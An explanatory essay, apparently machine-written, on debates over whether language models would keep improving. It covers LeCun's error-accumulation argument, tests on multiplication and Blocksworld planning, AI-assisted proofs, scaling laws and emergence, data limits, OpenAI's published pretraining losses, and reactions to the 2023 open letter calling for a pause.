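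In a 2023 discussion of the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one participant defended LeCun's argument by pointing out that language models learn from finished text. Chess books don't wrongly report that a queen has been captured, so a model that makes this mistake has no examples of how to recover from it and continues as if the queen were gone. The participant said that teaching it to recover would take a vast collection of its own mistakes, with corrections. Another participant replied that models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so errors do not simply accumulate.

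Both were partly right about the models of the time. In one participant's test, GPT-4 played sensible chess for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three illegal moves. In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

The collection of mistakes was easier to get than LeCun's defender expected, because a model can generate it. Developers have the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the attempts that succeed. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports small-scale experiments in which this raised models' accuracy on multiplication from about 0% to 100%. The models had first been trained on examples, as few as a tenth of which had the working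 written out.

### Multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun's slides cite, provided the best experimental support for his argument. It tested models on tasks that require many dependent steps, mainly multiplying long numbers. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew longer.

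Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions did not help with larger problems either. They continued training far beyond the point where it stopped improving, in two runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000, and saw no change.

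Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with every intermediate result as a node, to see where the models went wrong. A node has a *local error* if the model calculates it wrongly from correct inputs, and a *propagation error* if the model calculates it correctly from inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, as expected if mistakes accumulate. But the models did not always depend on their own working, since in one setting 82% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to memorised multiplication results.

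They also proved a version of LeCun's result for repeated calculations that allows for recovery and has the same limit, c/(c + e). They argued that c is tiny, because a model that starts from a wrong intermediate result will reach the right answer only by luck. That is fair for a model that never checks its earlier steps, but not for one that rereads its working and redoes doubtful steps.

Later models did much better at multiplication, mostly when they wrote more. According to figures cited in *Seq-VCR* (2024), GPT-4 got 77% of four-digit by four-digit problems right when it wrote out its steps, and 44% of five-digit by five-digit ones. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 14.2% on a harder multiplication test with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. If e were fixed, producing more tokens before the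 answer should have lowered GPT-5's accuracy instead of raising it. Writing out a calculation replaces one hard step with many easy ones and gives the model a chance to check them.

Long calculations are still difficult for models that can't write out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, but that even the leading models cannot do five-digit ones this way.

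Models also still make small mistakes. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy will probably make a mistake in a set of 100 problems, so its horizon can be short even when its average is excellent. This is LeCun's multiplication of probabilities applied to a series of questions, and a good reason not to let a model do thousands of unchecked sums. In the same tests, the larger Qwen2.5 models more often missed by an exact multiple of ten, as people do when they make a mistake in long multiplication. That suggests they were following a procedure rather than recalling answers.

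### Planning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested planning, another ability that LeCun said language models lacked. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a player rearranges coloured blocks into a given stack. The player moves one block at a time and may not pick up a block that has another on top. Given one worked example, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 of 600 puzzles with three to five blocks (34%). Of 50 people who each tried one puzzle, 39 succeeded (78%). On a second test, which involved delivering packages by truck and plane, GPT-4 solved 14%.

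The researchers then disguised Blocksworld by renaming the actions, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The prompt still explained the rules, and the change would not affect a conventional planning program. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the original puzzles but only one of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that it was matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

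This was strong evidence that GPT-4 planned badly, but weaker evidence that accumulating errors were the reason. A conventional planner needed only eight or nine moves for a typical puzzle, so GPT-4 was failing on plans too short for a small error rate to add up. Changing the names almost eliminated GPT-4's successes, even though it didn't make the plans any longer.

Another experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues counts against the premise that errors are permanent. They took 50 Blocksworld puzzles that GPT-4 had failed and had a checking program tell it what was wrong with each plan. GPT-4 solved 41 of them within 15 rounds of feedback, and these took fewer than four rounds on average. It solved only five of 50 disguised puzzles this way. Valmeekam and colleagues warned that GPT-4 could not do the checking itself, since language models were no better at verifying plans than at making them.

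In 2024 Kambhampati's group repeated the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. It still failed more often on longer puzzles, as LeCun would expect, though earlier models had failed at shorter lengths.

### Long tasks and long proofs

METR's measurements of agents on software tasks show the same pattern over hours of work. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the length of task that the measured agents complete half the time more than tripled. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, it fell by more than two-thirds over that period.

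The April model's results also don't fit a constant error rate very well. If the rate were constant, a model that succeeds half the time on 17.4-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.6 hours. METR's estimate for 80% success was only about three hours. Both estimates are uncertain, but the gap is what one would expect if some tasks suit the model much better than others. The model is less reliable on fairly short tasks than a constant rate implies, and more reliable on very long ones.

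Mathematics is a harsher test, because one false step can ruin a proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which can be short.

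The most famous problem that AI has helped to solve is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid.

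If each line is ten tokens long, a model would need an error rate of at most about one in 250 million tokens to have even odds of writing such a proof in one pass with no corrections. Nobody believes any model is that accurate. The models did not need to be, because Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again.

Alpöge also played a large part. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the models for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, still called the result "truly, genuinely amazing".

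LeCun could reply that a language model combined with a proof-checker and a mathematician is no longer just a language model, and that he had always expected transformers to be part of a larger system. This is partly fair, but the model in that system still writes one token after another, the feature he said doomed it. A proof-checker also can't explain GPT-5's multiplication, or the 98% that GPT-6 Astra scored on unpublished physics problems, where the model got no feedback on whether its answer was right. The formula correctly describes a model that writes without going back over its work, but developers have mostly stopped using models that way for difficult work.

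### LeCun's alternative

LeCun has continued to use the formula. At a New York University seminar in September 2025, he again called autoregressive models doomed, though according to PPC Land his slide now included the words "assuming independence of errors". He advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

LeCun made a different argument in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produces complicated results, and pointed out that models had solved Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun answered that predicting tokens works for language because a dictionary is finite. A video can continue in endless ways, and according to The Decoder, he said that 20 years of attempts to predict video pixel by pixel had failed to produce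 an understanding of physics.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He had clashed with its leadership over the direction of research, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that his startup, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to develop world models.

A world model predicts what will happen if a machine takes a particular action. LeCun's design works roughly as follows:

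1. One network turns what the machine sees into an abstract summary that leaves out irrelevant detail, such as the movement of individual leaves.
2. A second network takes this summary and a possible action, and predicts the summary of what comes next.
3. The machine tries out sequences of actions in this way and picks the one predicted to come closest to its goal without breaking any safety rules.

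LeCun's argument that such systems must learn from the senses rests partly on a comparison of data. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as a language model gets from text. By the 2025 seminar his two figures were nearly equal, because he had raised the one for text and divided the one for children by ten. Neither comparison establishes much, because most of what reaches the eye is almost identical to what reached it a moment earlier, so counting bytes is a poor way to measure how much a child has learned.

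The examples he gives from everyday life are more persuasive. In Seoul in October 2026 he noted that there was still no car that could drive itself anywhere, though teenagers learn to drive with a few hours' practice. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆* (2026), he now accepts that next-word prediction works very well for programming and mathematics, which he said involve predictable sequences. The word "predictable" fits poorly with a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, and in 2024 he had listed mathematics among the things that language models do badly. But success with proofs and programs can't show that he is wrong about the physical world, because a robot that drops a plate can't go back and try a different step, as a model can when a computer checks its proof in Lean and finds an error.

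Errors can accumulate in world models too. To look ten actions ahead, a machine feeds each prediction back into the model to make the next, and each may be slightly wrong. Dziri and colleagues noted that their proofs apply to any system that approximates a calculation step by step. Tech Times reports that in preprints from LeCun's own circle in May 2026, current world models were still brittle. LeCun wants machines to plan in a few large steps, such as getting to the airport and catching a flight to Paris, and to work out the details of each step separately. Machines can also observe the world again after each action and revise the plan. Language-model agents already do something similar when they run a program, read the error message and rewrite the faulty line.

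## Emergent abilities and whether larger models would keep improving

People who forecast in 2023 that language models would transform everything were usually thinking of later models rather than that year's, which made up sources and lost track of the board in chess games. They expected later models to be much better mainly because of scaling, since each generation had used more computation than the last and had been more capable. Critics who called the forecast overhyped meant that this improvement would stop, or that it would continue only on measures that don't matter outside a laboratory.

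### The power law

The optimists had good evidence that loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, would at least keep falling. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers calculate loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. If "chocolate" follows "I really like" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69, compared with 0.05 at a probability of 0.95.

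Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss followed a simple rule:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computation used in training, allocated as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much computation cuts the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much. But the rule held over eight orders of magnitude of computation, and design details, such as the number of layers in a network, made little difference. This suggested that developers could make progress by spending more money on computation.

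Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend leveling off, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. No theorem guarantees that the trend will continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits to data because the slope can change from one setting to another.

GPT-4 was the most impressive test of scaling laws in 2023. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without looking at partial results, and it was almost exactly right.

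### From loss to abilities

Users don't care about loss. They care whether a model can write a working program, and OpenAI tried to predict that too. It used HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate, the share of its attempts that work. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions based on models with at most a thousandth of its computation. It assumed that

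average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It reported very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and nearly as good ones for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

The method had a large gap, however. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the formula works only for problems that the small models solve at least once in many attempts. If they never solve a problem, their measured pass rate is zero, its logarithm is undefined, and there is no trend to extend. Most of the abilities that would make a model transformative involve problems that small models never solve.

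Some trends also reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when luck made the outcome suggest the opposite. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail, but it did better.

The problem remains. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published its models' losses in 2026, Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

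### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered striking cases of emergence. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. On a graph of score against model size, such an ability appears as a long flat line at the level of random guessing, followed by a steep climb.

| Task | Model in which the ability appeared | Parameters |
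|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion |
| TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, which tests understanding of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

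The last task gives sceptics reason for caution. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault, perhaps because it only predicts what comes next. They proposed training a model that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model that also only predicts what comes next, and it did better than guessing without a major design change.

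Some techniques also seemed to need a large model. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. In one experiment, training to follow written instructions made models of eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved a model of 68 billion. Wei and colleagues warned against treating such sizes as fixed, since better data can give a smaller model the same ability. Other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

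If abilities emerge without warning, nobody can say what the next model will be unable to do. This is a reason for uncertainty, although it gave optimists hope and alarmed people worried about dangerous AI. On dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, even the largest models of 2022 did no better than random guessing, and Wei and colleagues could not predict which of these tasks a larger model would master.

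### The scoring rule

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, of Stanford University, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities seemed to emerge suddenly because of how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores p⁵. LeCun's error formula multiplies probabilities in the same way, but here p rises as models grow.

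| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

Someone who looks only at the last column sees a model that can't do the task, followed by one that mostly can. Someone who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress. More generally, if L is the average loss per token on an answer of n tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is

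pⁿ = e^(−nL)

so a smooth fall in L can produce a sharp rise in the score. Taking the negative logarithm of the score gives nL, which falls as smoothly as the loss itself. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is probably a large part of why it worked.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they scored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, and the sudden jumps became gradual improvement. Second, they found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first in a multiple-choice question. Third, they used all-or-nothing scores to deliberately produce apparent emergence in small image-processing networks,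 which nobody had thought gained new abilities with size.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. Many of their examples were multiple-choice tasks with no long answer to get exactly right, and they could not use the falling loss to predict at what model size the score would rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues' second scoring rule answers the first objection fairly well, since a model can raise the probability of the right option for a long time before ranking it first, but it does not answer the second.

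Jason Wei and others also replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. They have a point, since a payroll system that gets four digits in five right is useless, and its users would say that the ability arrived when the errors stopped. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found Schaeffer and colleagues convincing and answered, also correctly, that if the score produces the jump, the jump is not evidence of anything special about language models. Partial credit can reveal progress that a pass mark hides, which is useful for predicting what a model will be able to do.

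### What people meant by "emergent"

Rogers and Luccioni found researchers using the word in at least four ways, for an ability that

- a model has although nobody trained it for that
- a model picked up from its pretraining data
- larger models have and smaller ones lack
- appears suddenly, at a size nobody foresaw.

A result can be emergent in one sense and unremarkable in another. A model that learns from its pretraining data has simply been trained successfully. If larger models do better, it may just be because they can memorise more text resembling the test. The evidence that abilities appear suddenly was thin, because developers mostly released models in a few sizes, such as 13 billion, 70 billion and more than 150 billion parameters. Rogers and Luccioni expected that models of intermediate sizes would show smooth improvement.

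Jason Wei granted this point about sizes but still found it puzzling that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models a thousand times smaller, while other abilities were unpredictable even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni replied that OpenAI had known in advance which test it wanted to predict and had designed its training to be predictable. The comparison is therefore a little unfair, but it still means people should expect surprises on tests nobody planned for, including most of what users try.

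In the sense most relevant to hype, an emergent ability is one that a model could not have learned from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no evidence for any such ability, and pointed out that nobody could find any for ChatGPT while OpenAI kept its data secret. This is a fair reply to people who described new skills as if they came from nowhere, but a much weaker objection to the forecast that models would become transformative. If a model learns mathematics from textbooks and then proves new theorems, its results are new even though it had plenty of relevant training data.

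### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus made the opposite forecast in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, in a Nautilus magazine essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He accepted that larger models predicted text better, but thought this was the wrong measure and that scaling had not brought genuine comprehension. He cited signs that scaling was faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. People often quote the title as if he had said that language models would stop improving altogether, but his claim was more specific. He also compared scaling laws to Moore's law, which is an observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, not a law of nature. His remedy was to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

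A year later, GPT-4's results counted against Marcus in two of the three areas. The model scored 92.0% on a set of grade-school math problems, up from 57.1% for GPT-3.5, and 87.5% on a test of common sense about what pronouns refer to, up from 81.6%. The math gain is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks because OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. Marcus did better on truthfulness, as OpenAI conceded that GPT-4 still made up facts and had limitations similar to those of earlier models. He also forecast that chatbots would disappoint commercially, largely because of this unreliability.

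### Whether the text would run out

Another reason to expect progress to slow was that scaling requires more text as well as more computation. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model with eight times as many parameters needs about five times as much data. DeepMind's later work suggested that models need even more. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used similar computation, but outperformed it because DeepMind trained it on far more text. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, of the research group Epoch, estimated that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised their estimate, projecting that models would be using all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

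Rogers and Luccioni explained that computation alone could not solve the problem. It "can only take us as far as the data goes", because new knowledge about the world has to come from sources that people have made. A program learning chess or Go, by contrast, can produce endless new games by playing against itself, and the rules determine who won.

This was a good argument in 2024, but it applies to fewer fields now. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, models learn from their own successful attempts, much as a Go program does. History and medicine still have no comparable automatic check.

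Better selection of text has also helped. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the published training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collection of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved the models as much as multiplying computation by 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. Small models, the only kind they trained, gain more from careful selection than larger ones because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality text. They doubt that efficiency was the main benefit of the newer recipes, many of which let developers train much larger models without the training breaking down.

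Selection can't continue indefinitely with a fixed stock of text. Patel and Han think pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data (text generated by models) did not help much. They did not test this, and they have no particular reason to expect that synthetic data won't help much.

### The slowdown and the turn to reasoning

Reports in November 2024 suggested that the pessimists might be right. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a lecture the next month, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to supply training data.

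By then developers had already found that they could scale reinforcement learning too. OpenAI had used it to further train o1, its first reasoning model, released in September. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149. Those scores appear to come from an index kept by Epoch AI (formerly Epoch), on which the best models have lately gained about 17 points a year. So the change in training raised the score by more than a year of ordinary progress would, with almost no improvement in predicting text.

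Overall progress sped up while pretraining seemed to be stuck. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, and finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast afterward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of four measures, and reports that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The measures differ but cover some of the same models, so they don't independently confirm each other. Still, they show little sign of progress stalling.

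### The loss record of November 2026

For years outsiders had to guess whether pretraining had stalled, because laboratories kept their pretraining losses secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore track and compare how well their models do this.

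In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity correspondingly fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

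Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from what it did after pretraining. This is the closest the record comes to the wall Marcus described, and people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were describing a real slowdown. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, which suggests that increasing model size still lowered the loss when OpenAI paid for it. Reinforcement learning is also a form of deep learning, so the models' gains in those years count against Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, even if they support his doubts about size alone.

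The sudden acceleration is harder to interpret. Under a power law, steady growth in computation should lower the loss by ever smaller amounts, so something else must have changed. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused computing power available. The acceleration coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in similar terms. If gw is right, the pace should slow again once OpenAI has caught up.

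Part of the bend might also come from OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If it did not correct for this, the earlier models improved more than the graph shows, and the later acceleration is exaggerated. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and objects that recent models see more code in training, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admitted its test sample was small.

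Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked the complaint about code on 19 downloadable reasoning models and found that it made little difference whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. Among models that predicted text equally well, capability still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The 19 included none of OpenAI's closed models, so the figure may not apply to them. But it fits the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, and suggests that a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed about half of the progress.

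Anthropic published its own curve in December, which also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of better training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. The 2020 scaling laws can't be used to predict whether that will happen, because they describe the effect of more computation when training methods stay much the same.

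## The open letter asking for a pause, and the charge that it was hype

Some people who expected language models to keep improving wanted developers to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked them to in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. FLI is a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. Critics called the letter hype, meaning that it exaggerated what the models could do and that such exaggeration can help sell a product even when it is frightening.

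### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", publicly and verifiably, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

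The letter took some large claims about capability for granted. It described AI systems as "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and cited only Microsoft's paper calling GPT-4 an early AGI and OpenAI's own report on the model. OpenAI sold GPT-4, and Microsoft was its main investor. FLI also wrote of a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. The word "minds" assumes something unproven, but developers couldn't predict which abilities a larger model would have, and the case for a pause needs little more than that. Someone could think GPT-4 was bad at law and worse at programming, and still oppose building a far larger model without knowing what it would do.

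More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time it made the news on 29 March. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as Mila, his institute in Quebec, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, names Gary Marcus as one of the first signatories. Marcus doubted that larger models brought real comprehension, but he feared that people might use them for harmful purposes, including mass propaganda and terrorism.

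PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some of the signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and Xi Jinping, China's president, and that FLI then began to verify names. FLI now counts 31,810 signatures. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 within two months of the letter's publication, but that figure may include names that FLI had not yet checked.

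Struckman and Kupiec, writing for a course at MIT, wanted to know why people had signed. They emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The sample was small and included only people who chose to reply, but it shows that people could sign the letter without having much faith in it.

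### The replies

The first research FLI cited on the risks of AI was the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who published a critical reply the same week. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In their view, the harms of AI already existed and came from the people and companies that used it. They worried about exploited workers, discrimination and the concentration of power, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices, according to the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

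Margaret Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She was right, because FLI gave no measure of power. A laboratory could have trained a smaller model on better data and claimed to be complying. Mitchell added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

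The objection that the letter distracted people from present harms is weaker than the objection that it exaggerated what the machines could do. FLI's first question to readers was whether to let machines fill the news with propaganda, which is a present harm, and several of its proposed remedies would help against discrimination as much as against a rogue machine. A regulator with the power to audit AI systems could look for both problems, although attention is limited and extinction makes better headlines than unfair decisions about housing.

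A language-model researcher quoted by Murray, in an article for the University of California, declined to sign the letter for a related reason. He thought the real danger was that the models were "misleadingly intelligent". They seemed good enough for companies to use in critical applications but were less reliable than they looked. On this view, the hype was dangerous, and a letter about digital minds that might replace humanity would add to it.

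LeCun disputed the letter's premise that dangerously capable systems were near. In a broadcast with Andrew Ng in April, he argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He also thought it was too early to design safety measures for human-level AI, before anyone had a workable design for the AI itself. If his technical case against language models was correct, a pause on training them would be pointless. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, also rejected the letter's picture of AI, but they distrusted the companies building the technology, while LeCun was enthusiastic about it.

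Other critics thought the danger was real and that six months was far too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign and explained why in a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. Mati, in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, supported the letter but thought a pause by only a few laboratories would probably have done harm. Mati wanted humanity to get better at pausing a technology together.

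Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a good objection to pausing for technical research, but a weaker one to the rest of FLI's plan, because setting up a regulator or an audit system takes years and does not require a dangerous model to practise on.

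No major laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company might have been able to comply with little change to its plans.

### Why Hinton left Google

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the letter. He doubted a pause would work, because Chinese developers would carry on if American ones stopped. At the start of May 2023, aged 75, he left Google after ten years so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, though he said Google had acted responsibly. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Within days he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

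Hinton had spent decades trying to make computers learn as the brain does, and had assumed that the brain did it better. Two things changed his mind. First, a large language model knew far more facts than any one person, though it had perhaps a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. This suggested to him that the model's way of learning might be better. Second, identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share what they learned by exchanging the numbers that store it, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words.

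The comparison of connections is shaky, because a model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and storing facts is only part of intelligence. The point about copies is stronger, because it describes a lasting advantage of digital machines that would hold even if the chatbots of 2023 were rather stupid.

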